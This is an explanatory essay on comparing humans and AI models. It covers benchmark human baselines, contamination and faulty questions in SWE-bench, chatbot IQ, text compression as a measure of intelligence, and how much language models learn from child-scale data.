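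People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. This figure includes many puzzles that the researchers later dropped because fewer than two people had solved any part of them. It also counts an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, so people who glanced at a puzzle and moved on may have lowered the average. For the final set, Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 66% of attempts, or 75% when the results were grouped by task.

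These last two figures can differ because some tasks have more attempts than others. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten people try a hard task and five solve it. Seven of the twelve attempts succeed, which is 58%, but the average of the two tasks' success rates is 75%.

The researchers also report that at least two people solved each task in the final set. By that standard, the human score is 100%. A machine that scored 70% would be above human level, below it, or far below it, depending on whether human level means 66%, 75% or 100%. In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, well below all three figures.

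The 100% figure is a group result, so it doesn't show that any one person could solve every task. If each person had a 66% chance of solving each task, and eight people tried each one, 99.7% of the tasks would be solved by at least two people. Real tasks vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how people who often fail individually can have a near-perfect record as a group. The same thing happened with the first version of the test, when *H-ARC* (2024) gave each puzzle to about ten people recruited online, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

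Both kinds of score are useful. Because two ordinary people solved each puzzle, a machine's failure can't be blamed on an impossible question. The average score is better for predicting whether a machine would beat a person picked at random. Falling short of the panel's combined score doesn't make a machine subhuman, because nearly every member of the panel would fall short of it too.

### Questions the machine has seen, and questions with wrong answers

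Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. Models train on so much of the internet that this is hard to avoid. One sign is a lower score on newer questions. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty questions. Its 500 programming problems come from public software projects. The model has to fix a bug in each, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included, and AI companies used the benchmark widely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

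OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct fixes that differed in some detail from the original programmer's. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for, and 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, not to the whole benchmark.

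If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that and 100% came from bad questions, though a reader might have concluded that models still couldn't do a fifth of the work. What a model remembered could also raise its score. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

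OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some fixes, and Google's model recited one problem's description and solution when given only its identification number. Bad tests had lowered scores and memorisation had raised them, and the two effects could not be separated using the final percentage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

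OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, and a separate review using AI agents counted 200. Even on the lower count, only 73% of the tasks were sound, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, which was possible because some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete fix.

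Keeping the questions secret helps, but scores can still reveal information about them. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Each score revealed very little, but competitors could learn something by changing their programs and seeing whether the score rose.

Faulty questions can also favour machines over people. One SuperGLUE question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key lists "true", so a person who reads carefully loses the mark. Declerck and colleagues point out that, unlike people, a machine trained on similar questions can pick up accidental patterns in the data and give the expected answer without good evidence.

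### What a chatbot's IQ means

A test with sound, secret questions can still lack construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The clearest example is giving a chatbot an IQ test.

An IQ compares a person with others of the same age. The average is 100, and about 2% of people score above 130. The score is interesting because it also predicts abilities the test didn't measure. People's mental abilities tend to go together, so someone with an IQ of 130 can probably learn a new job quickly. Psychologists established these links by studying people.

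A test that works for people may not work for a machine. The Yale Review notes that tests designed for people assume that nobody taking them has memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. It also argues that one skill is a much poorer guide to similar skills in AI than in people. In an extreme case, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A chatbot also has no age group to compare it with.

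A news report that gives a chatbot's IQ as 130 can reasonably mean that the chatbot answered about as many questions correctly as a person with that IQ. That is a real result if the questions weren't in the chatbot's training data, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot would match that person at work, or even on a different IQ test. To support those claims, researchers would have to show that the score predicts how well machines do on other tasks. Krakauer's general factor may help predict how models rank against each other, but not how they rank against people.

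Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, would replace the single score with a profile that includes how easily a model gives in to pressure and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A profile would avoid some of the false precision of an IQ, though each item would need the same evidence of validity.

### Bias for and against machines

Some researchers think the usual tests are biased in favour of humans. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people treat a language model's successes with suspicion but take its failures at face value. They also object to dismissing a success because the machine reached the answer in an unfamiliar way. A model that had learned a general method of addition could really add, even if no person adds that way, unlike a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums.

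Another way to favour humans is to overestimate their abilities. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", and argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics have been far more sceptical of machines' scores than of the human performance they compare them with. Results on ARC-AGI-2 support him, because ordinary people failed its puzzles about a third of the time, even though a critic can fairly describe every puzzle as solvable by ordinary people.

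The opposite charge is that people see a human mind in fluent text. The Yale Review argues that chatbots seem like individuals partly because they write well and call themselves "I", which makes it feel natural to give them IQ tests. It discusses the alternative view that they are more like a library or a printing press, a technology for accessing what people have already worked out. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a model can write "I may be wrong" while its confidence bears little relation to how often it is right. Writing that phrase is therefore not evidence that a model is modest or knows its limits.

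Both charges are often correct, and researchers can check either by changing the test. They can remove a suspected obstacle from a test the machine failed, or a suspected shortcut from one it passed, and see whether the result changes. Researchers at Apple removed a suspected shortcut in 2025 by adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. A comparison with people would require giving them the altered problems too, since schoolchildren also fall for irrelevant numbers.

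It can be hard to say what counts as an obstacle. Language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a program. They attributed the errors to poor counting, not to a failure to reason by analogy. One could equally say that a general ability to reason by analogy ought to include keeping track of an unfamiliar order. Giving the model a counting tool would show whether counting was the problem, though any success would be the combined work of the model and the tool.

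Defenders of a machine may explain away every failure as a matter of format. That explanation is credible only when someone has found the change that makes the failure disappear, as Lampinen did. The distinction between ability and performance matters less for many practical purposes. An employer who needs correct invoices does not benefit from a machine's hidden ability to produce them, and can accept an inhuman method as long as the machine keeps getting them right when the invoices change.

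### Questions to ask about a claimed win

- Which machine took the test, and with what harness, tools and amount of computing?
- Who were the people, how many were there, and did they have a good reason to try hard?
- Did both sides get the same questions, instructions, practice and time?
- Is the human score an average, a majority vote or the best attempt?
- Could the machine have seen the questions or answers in training?
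- How many of the questions are faulty, and which side do the faults help?
- If someone rewords the questions or removes a possible shortcut, what happens to each side's score?
- Is there evidence that a high score predicts anything else about a machine, or only about a person?

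## Do machines compress information better than people do?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a task people can also attempt. When researchers compared people with models, even small models from 2021 did better. Anything that predicts text well can also compress it, and some researchers treat compression as a measure of intelligence.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

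Lossless compression shrinks a file but lets a computer restore the original exactly. A compressor gives shorter codes to more likely symbols. The ideal code for a symbol with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*). Language models are trained to reduce the same quantity, called the logarithmic loss, so a model with a lower loss on a text can store that text in a smaller file.

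Two predictors can both rank "butter" as the most likely word after "She spread her toast with", but one may give it a higher probability than the other.

| Next word | Bold predictor | Cautious predictor |
|---|---|---|
| butter | probability 1/2, 1 bit | probability 1/8, 3 bits |
| honey | probability 1/64, 6 bits | probability 1/16, 4 bits |

If "butter" comes next three times out of four and "honey" the rest of the time, the bold predictor needs an average of 2.25 bits and the cautious one needs 3.25. If the two words are equally common, both need 3.5 bits. Limited to one guess, both predictors would say "butter" and be right equally often, but compression also depends on how closely a predictor's probabilities match how often each word occurs.

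A method called arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into a compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the text "AIXI". The compressor starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its probability. "A" has a probability of 0.45, so it gets 0 to 0.45. The compressor then divides that range among the possible second letters, and "I", with a probability of 0.6, gets 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the compressor writes a binary number that identifies the remaining range, which takes seven bits. Each halving of the range adds one bit, so likely letters need fewer bits because they shrink the range less.

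To restore the text, a second computer must run an exact copy of the model and check which letter's share contains the number. A person would need a duplicate who made identical predictions, so researchers can't ask people to compress a file this way. They have to estimate how well people would compress text from how well they predict it.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Delétang and colleagues tried it with gzip, a common compression program, by checking how much each possible next symbol lengthened the compressed file. Gzip's completions of half-finished images were much noisier than a language model's.

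Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that a good predictor always yields a good compressor, with a loss of at most two bits over the whole text. The reverse can fail, but it holds for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, so that texts earlier in the alphabet get earlier codes. With such a compressor, all texts that begin "the cat" have neighbouring codes. A program can find where that block of codes starts and ends, and the block's share of all codes gives the probability that a text begins that way.

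Without that order, a perfect compressor may be useless for prediction. Imagine files that each contain a scrambled number followed by the original number. A compressor can keep only the original, because anyone can scramble it again. A predictor reading from left to right sees the scrambled version first, and would have to unscramble it to predict what follows. Mazor and colleagues prove that such cases exist if one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it. Ordinary text may contain little such structure.

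### Why compression might measure intelligence

The more regularities a program finds in data, the more it can compress them. If a file contains a million multiplication problems with their answers, a program that can multiply needs to store only the problems, but one that can't do arithmetic has to store every answer too. Similarly, a program that encodes historical facts can store a history book in less space because it can better predict the dates and names.

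Mazor and colleagues trace this line of thought to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, Matthew Mahoney proposed in 1999 that AI should be tested on predicting the next character of a text, since doing this very well requires understanding the text. Mahoney found it comforting that "compression, like AI, is still unsolved". Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the Legg-Hutter score, has a more general reason for linking compression to intelligence. His ideal agent, AIXI, favours the shortest programs that fit what it has seen, and a short program that reproduces some data is a compressed version of that data.

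Hutter put the idea into practice with the Hutter Prize. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* asks entrants to compress the first gigabyte of an English Wikipedia snapshot to less than the current record of about 110 megabytes. The attraction is that "intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers". Bowery's *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (2020), written when the fund grew to €500,000, described the file as about as much text as a person can read in a lifetime.

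According to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, an entry that beats the record by some percentage earns that percentage of the fund, so a 10% improvement would pay €50,000. The contest had paid out only €29,945 by its eighth award. The rules forbid the decompressor from using outside information, so an entry must include any information about English or the world that it relies on.

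A separate competition, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, uses the same file but allows much more computing. Hurwitz and colleagues report that by September 2026 its leading entry, which uses neural networks, had compressed the file to about 97 megabytes, including the program. Gzip compresses it to about 323 megabytes.

The essay *hutter prize* calls the contest "impeccable in theory" but objects that one gigabyte is far too little text for modern AI. A large model takes up more space than it can save on so small a file, so the rules exclude the systems that have learned most about human knowledge. The essay proposes instead to test entrants on text that appears after they submit, and to let them build on the previous champion's predictions.

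### How well language models compress text, images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. They compared it with several ordinary compressors. The best of these on all three kinds of data was LZMA2, which the program 7-Zip uses. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

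| Data | LZMA2 | Chinchilla, without counting the model | Chinchilla, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 23.0% | 8.3% | 14,008% |
| Photographs | 57.9% | 48.0% | 14,048% |
| Speech | 29.9% | 21.0% | 14,021% |

The paper's abstract gives better results for photographs and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%. By either set of figures, Chinchilla beat PNG, a format designed for images, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, although its developers had trained it on text. The researchers think it unlikely that this text included much image or sound data. They think the model did well because it can pick up patterns from the part of the file it has already read.

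The last column looks absurd because it counts the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes, while the file takes up one. Whether to count the model depends on what the comparison is for. Someone sending the file to a friend who doesn't have Chinchilla should count it, but someone who already has Chinchilla and wants to know how well it predicts shouldn't. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before its savings over LZMA2 equaled the model's size.

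Counting a model's size as part of the compressed file penalizes smaller models much less. Delétang and colleagues trained one with 3.2 million parameters on part of Wikipedia, and it compressed the Wikipedia file to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with the model included. But what it had learned was useful only for text, and it more than doubled the size of the photographs.

The compressed size can also include the training program instead of the trained parameters. Both computers then start with an untrained network and train it in the same way as they work through the file. The network has to learn everything from the file, so the compressed size measures the learning procedure more than the finished model. Delétang and colleagues didn't test this, because training during both compression and decompression would have taken a great deal of computation.

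There is no agreed way to measure the size of a person's knowledge, so comparisons with people count neither that nor the size of the model. The relevant figure for Wikipedia is therefore Chinchilla's 8.3%, or about 0.66 bits per character. Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data, so memorization may have helped.

### People and language models at guessing the next token

Some early comparisons favoured people. They used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits, so lower is better. A predictor with an average loss of three bits per word has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A 2020 presentation put perplexity at about 12 for people and 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3, which made people seem well ahead.

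Researchers had estimated the human figure from people's ratings of how human some sentences seemed, not from people's predictions. They fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, then extended it far beyond the data. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) rejected this estimate in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They knew of no earlier study that had directly compared people with modern language models on ordinary web text, so they built two online games to make the comparison.

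In one game, 60 people read through passages of web text and guessed each token before seeing it. They were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab, or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. They averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, got 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million, did better than every participant.

Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Five hours is very little compared with a model's training, though. The researchers think some people might overtake small models with enough practice, but they doubt that even the best people could beat much larger ones.

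The tokens also put people at a disadvantage. A token can be a fragment of a word or an odd piece of punctuation, and the participants hadn't studied how the models' software divides text. The game prevented them from entering impossible tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases in which players couldn't enter the right answer. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably.

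The researchers weren't sure why. People may have struggled with the fragments or favoured whole words when guessing. The filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. So the experiment shows that models are better at predicting tokens, but it is less certain how much better they are at predicting language.

Counting correct guesses ignores the rest of the probabilities, as with the bold and cautious predictors, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that people and models predict the next token equally well. The other game was designed to measure those probabilities. No one could give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so players compared two at a time. They read up to 120 tokens of text and saw the real next token beside one generated by a small model, GPT-2 small. They then chose one of eleven percentages, from 1% to 99%, for how likely one of the two was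 to be real. An answer of 80% meant the player thought that token was four times as likely as the other.

Enough of these comparisons can reveal the probability a person gives the real token. Suppose there are only four tokens, and a person thinks the real one is twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as each of the other two. If the real token counts as 1, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2, so the real token has a probability of 1/2. The researchers couldn't ask about 50,000 alternatives, so they sampled about ten for each passage. GPT-2 small mostly generated likely tokens, so they weighted each answer to correct for this.

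The 54 players had a high perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people were worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, at judging how likely one token was relative to another. Removing tokens that weren't whole words didn't change this conclusion.

The estimate is rough. It covers only 120 passages and assumes that all players had the same probabilities in mind. Sampling so few alternatives makes any predictor look better than it is, by up to half a bit in the researchers' checks. Other flaws make people look worse than they are. The scoring system confused some players, and the lowest answer allowed was 1%, so players couldn't say that one token was a thousand times less likely than another. The researchers think the high perplexity partly reflects people's difficulty in stating probabilities rather than a lack of knowledge about language.

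### Shannon's estimate

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right. He used how often the person needed one guess, two guesses and so on to calculate how much information the letters carried. If the first guess were always right, the text would contain no new information for that person. With 100 letters of context, he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

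Shannon worked out the probabilities from the record of guesses, so the person never had to state one. His method measures what people know about the next letter, while the two-token game also measures how well they can express that knowledge as probabilities.

Chinchilla's 0.66 bits per character is close to the low end of Shannon's range, so it may have matched or beaten Shannon's reader, but the texts are too different to be sure. Shannon used ordinary prose with 26 letters and a space. The Wikipedia file has capitals, numbers and a lot of repetitive formatting code, some of which is very easy to predict.

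At about four characters per token, Shannon's range corresponds roughly to a perplexity between 5 and 37. Shlegeris and colleagues report a perplexity of about 29 for GPT-Neo-125M and 12 for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, both on a large mixed collection of text. People could therefore be better than GPT-J or worse than GPT-Neo-125M and still fall within Shannon's range. The direct experiments are better evidence that models are ahead, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers collect people's guesses.

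### Whether better compressors are more capable

Among language models, compression predicts other abilities well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematical papers. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on.

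Models that needed fewer bits to compress text scored higher on benchmarks, and the relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of −0.93. A model's compression predicted its average benchmark score with a typical error of about three percentage points. Compression of mathematical papers predicted mathematical ability much better than compression of general web pages did.

"Intelligence" here means the average benchmark score, so the title overstates the result. Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, as Krakauer found, and developers who use more data and computing usually improve both compression and benchmark results. The correlation therefore doesn't show that compression makes a model capable, but it does make compression a useful way to compare models, especially when a benchmark's questions may have leaked.

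Huang and colleagues tested only models, and the relationship they found clearly doesn't extend to people. People guess tokens less accurately than GPT-Neo-125M, so if the relationship held for them, they would also be worse at mathematics and programming. Yet many schoolchildren can solve problems that a model of that size can't.

The relationship may not hold for every kind of model. Huang and colleagues excluded models that had been further trained as assistants, because that training teaches them to predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text. A developer can therefore make a model more useful while making it worse at compressing text in general.

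### Human categories and the model's own measure

People also compress information by putting things into categories. The word "bird" stands for thousands of species, and anyone who hears it can guess that the animal has feathers and lays eggs. This differs from shrinking a file because nobody can recover "robin" from "bird". Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Tokens to Thoughts* whether language models form categories as people do.

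Researchers used three classic studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories, such as furniture or fruit. For each of more than 40 models, they took every item's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Words with similar embeddings lie close together, so a program can group them by distance.

The models' groups resembled the human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was about 0.55 when the researchers used each model's best layer. The models matched human judgments much less closely on which items are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and the researchers checked whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" inside the model. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013,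 reached 0.35 to 0.44.

Shani and colleagues then compared how efficiently people and models group the items, using a score in which lower is better:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is, so a few broad groups have low complexity. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve more meaning and allow more flexible thinking.

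This conclusion doesn't follow, because the design of the test favours the model. The researchers measured distortion in the model's own embedding space, and they made the model's groups with k-means, which searches for groups with the smallest average squared distance from their centres in that same space. The people who produced the human categories never saw the embeddings, so their categories could score badly on this test even if they were perfect by another standard.

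The complexity part has a similar problem. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when all the groups are the same size. Ten equal groups have a complexity of about 3.3 bits, and ten uneven ones have less. The psychologists who compiled the lists decided how many items to put in each category, so the human complexity score partly reflects how they designed their experiments.

The model's win was to be expected, though it wasn't mathematically certain, because k-means doesn't always find the best groups and doesn't try to reduce complexity. A useful check would score one model's groups in another model's embedding space. If those groups also did worse than the second model's own, the human result would be weak evidence about people in particular. A better test would avoid both sides' measures of similarity and measure how well each set of categories predicts facts about a new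 item, such as whether an unfamiliar animal lays eggs.

There is also little evidence that the score measures anything like intelligence. Among 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between the score and results on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They see this as a sign that human inefficiency serves some other purpose. It could equally mean that the score misses most of what makes a person or a model capable.

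The finding about typical items doesn't depend on the score, so it is stronger evidence of a difference. But distance between embeddings is only one way to find out what a model has learned. If asked, a model might still rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test leading commercial systems such as GPT-5.

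### Better compression or a different goal

Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, even though they predict tokens less well. Writing a sensible sentence takes only one good continuation, but predicting well requires giving suitable probabilities to every continuation that someone might have written, including misspellings, website menus and the names of obscure people.

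Lossless compression also counts every bit equally, whatever it means. A random seven-digit phone number takes about 23 bits to store, while the word "not" in a medical report might take three and matter far more. People usually keep what matters and forget the rest. Shani and colleagues give the example of someone who hears "There was a large brown Labrador barking loudly near the playground" and remembers a big scary dog near some children. A lossless compressor would get no credit for a summary like that, however good.

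So most of the machines' lead comes from a difference in goals. Language models are trained to reduce their loss on every token, while people learn language to understand others and be understood. Among models trained in similar ways, a better compressor is probably more capable. That inference fails between a model and a person, because the person can be worse at prediction but much better at using what they know.

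The different goal doesn't explain the whole result. Predicting text draws on knowledge of facts, grammar and how people behave, and models have a great deal of it. Judging probabilities accurately is useful to people too, for instance to a doctor deciding whether a test is worth its risks. If people do badly at the two-token game because they judge probabilities poorly, that weakness also affects them outside the game.

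## Who learns more from the same amount of data?

The language models that beat people at predicting text had also been trained on far more of it than people read, so their win doesn't show that they learn better. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suspects that they do. In interviews in 2023 he pointed out that a large chatbot has about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot stores far more knowledge than any one person. Its learning procedure, backpropagation, may therefore be better than the brain's at fitting a lot of knowledge into few connections. In a panel discussion recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre on intelligence at MIT, he called such systems "probably just a better form of intelligence", one that couldn't have evolved because it uses so much energy.

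### What Hinton's argument assumes

In this argument, a parameter and a synapse, the junction between two brain cells, count as similar units of storage. But a parameter is a single number, whereas a synapse is a living structure whose strength changes with recent activity, so it may store more than one number, or store a number less reliably. The brain also uses many of its connections to see, move and run the body, which a chatbot doesn't have to do. If only one connection in a hundred held knowledge that people can put into words, the brain would have about as many connections for that knowledge as the chatbot has parameters.

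The chatbot can probably state more facts than a person can. Hinton told the panel that GPT-4 knew about 10,000 times as much as a person. This was a rough guess, and it leaves out knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg.

The most doubtful assumption is that the learning procedure explains the difference, because the model has also had far more data to learn from. Hinton himself has offered another explanation of the same numbers. A person has a vast number of connections and little experience, while a model has few connections and a vast amount of data. Someone aged 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so they have about 100,000 connections for every second of life. The brain may be good at learning a lot from each experience by using many connections, while backpropagation may be good at fitting a lot of data into few connections. If so, they suit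 different conditions, and neither is the better learner in general.

### How much more text a model reads

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compares the roughly 100 million words a 13-year-old may have encountered with the training data of Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3, an open model, in 2024 and trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or roughly 110,000 times as many as the teenager may have encountered.

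Trhlik and colleagues describe the gap as three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times), but by their own figures it is about five (100,000 times). The smaller ratio fits older models such as GPT-3, which learned from about 300 billion tokens in 2020, around 2,000 times a teenager's total. The gap has since widened. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its open model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 270,000 times a teenager's total.

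Estimates of how many words children hear also vary. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a range of 10 million to 100 million during early development. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites about 50 million by age five, which is a faster rate than 100 million by age 13. Even if the child's word count were off by a factor of ten, the model would still have seen more than 10,000 times as many words.

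Whether a model or a person looks like the better learner depends on whether we measure knowledge per connection or per word read. Suppose Hinton is right that a model knows 10,000 times as much as a person. With a hundredth of the connections, it would store a million times as much per connection. But if it has read 110,000 times as much text, it would have learned only about a tenth as much per word.

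Neither ratio cleanly measures the learning procedure. Text is repetitive, so a reader usually learns less from the billionth word than from the thousandth, and any learner that reads more will look worse per word. A child who read 11 trillion words would also learn little from most of them. A fairer comparison gives both learners the same amount of text.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

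The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Its best-known grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

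Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Adults tested in 2020 for the paper that introduced BLiMP scored close to 90% individually, and 96% when their answers were combined. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five. The GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words had about twice as many as a five-year-old has heard, and it still scored slightly lower than the individual adults.

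GPT-BERT also went over its text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers at first allowed unlimited passes, reasoning that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. One entry, LTG-BERT, made 1,500 passes, according to Trhlik and colleagues, which comes to 150 billion words on a corpus of 100 million. In 2025 the organisers set a limit of ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that dozens or hundreds of repeats are implausible for a child and favour teams with more computing power.

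Scores are lower under this limit. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) lists a score of 79% for a version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words and kept to ten passes. The paper's own model, which runs the text through the same layer of the network repeatedly, scored 81%. The 2026 competition added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The best English score in that category was 80.75% in early May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

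Better designs have closed part of the gap without extra data. GPT-2, an older design trained only to predict the next token, scored 75% in Bazin and colleagues' comparison after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT is also trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The human way of learning is therefore ahead of the best methods researchers have found so far, but this doesn't prove that it is ahead of every possible method.

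#### Grammar that children rarely hear

The models do much worse on some harder rules. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first. The rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and children hear few sentences that reveal it. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must therefore be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 100 million words were barely above chance at forming questions, whatever text they had learned from.

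Hinton told the panel that language models had put an end to Chomsky's view, because they learn grammar without any built-in knowledge of it. Bazin and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow, since models need "inhuman amounts of data" to learn grammar consistently. Chomsky's argument was about how much a child can learn from very little data. Bazin and colleagues add that the models' failures don't prove Chomsky right either, because a better design without built-in grammar might succeed.

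Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the competition, are more positive. They conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's. The two assessments mostly agree on the scores. The 81% should impress anyone who expected a network to need trillions of words to learn ordinary grammar, but there is still no working model of how a five-year-old forms questions.

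#### Speech from individual families

The competition's text is not very childlike. The 2024 winner took only about a tenth of its training data from speech to children. It also used Cosmopedia, a collection of text that a language model wrote, so it may have benefited indirectly from the far larger amount of text used to train that model.

Feng and colleagues used data closer to what children actually hear. They took transcripts from BabyView, a set of videos of children aged six months to three years, filmed at home from the child's point of view. They trained a separate model on the speech recorded in each of 20 English-speaking families, then trained others on the speech from all the families combined. The table shows their results beside those of Gülbahar and colleagues. Ranges cover four network designs, and guessing would score 50% on every test.

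| Training text | Grammar | Properties of things | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20 families) | 55–58% | 50% | 50% |
| All 20 families, 2.8 million tokens | 63–67% | 50–51% | 50% |
| BabyLM text, 10 million words | 72% | 53% | 52% |
| BabyLM text, 100 million words | 81% | 60% | 55% |

The top two rows use an easier grammar test with a child's vocabulary, so their grammar scores aren't strictly comparable with those below. The property test checks whether a model gives a made-up creature the properties of a bird after reading that it is a kind of bird. The world knowledge test checks whether a model can pick the plausible one of two endings to a situation.

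Feng and colleagues describe the results for grammar as "acceptable scaling", meaning that the models improved steadily with more speech, though their scores were low. The models improved more slowly on tests of meaning. Their ratings of how similar two words are correlated only weakly with people's ratings, averaging 0.03 to 0.05 after training on one family's speech and 0.09 to 0.17 after training on all 20 families'. On world knowledge they scored at about chance, however much speech they were trained on. The researchers suggest that talk at home doesn't contain enough about the wider world, and that children may learn the rest from books and outings.

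These models had far less speech to learn from than a toddler does, though. The largest set of transcripts from one family came to about 725,000 tokens, roughly what a child hears in three or four weeks at ten million words a year. A toddler who had heard only that much speech would also know little about the world. The results show what these networks can learn from very small samples, but not how a model would do with everything a three-year-old has heard, which nobody has recorded.

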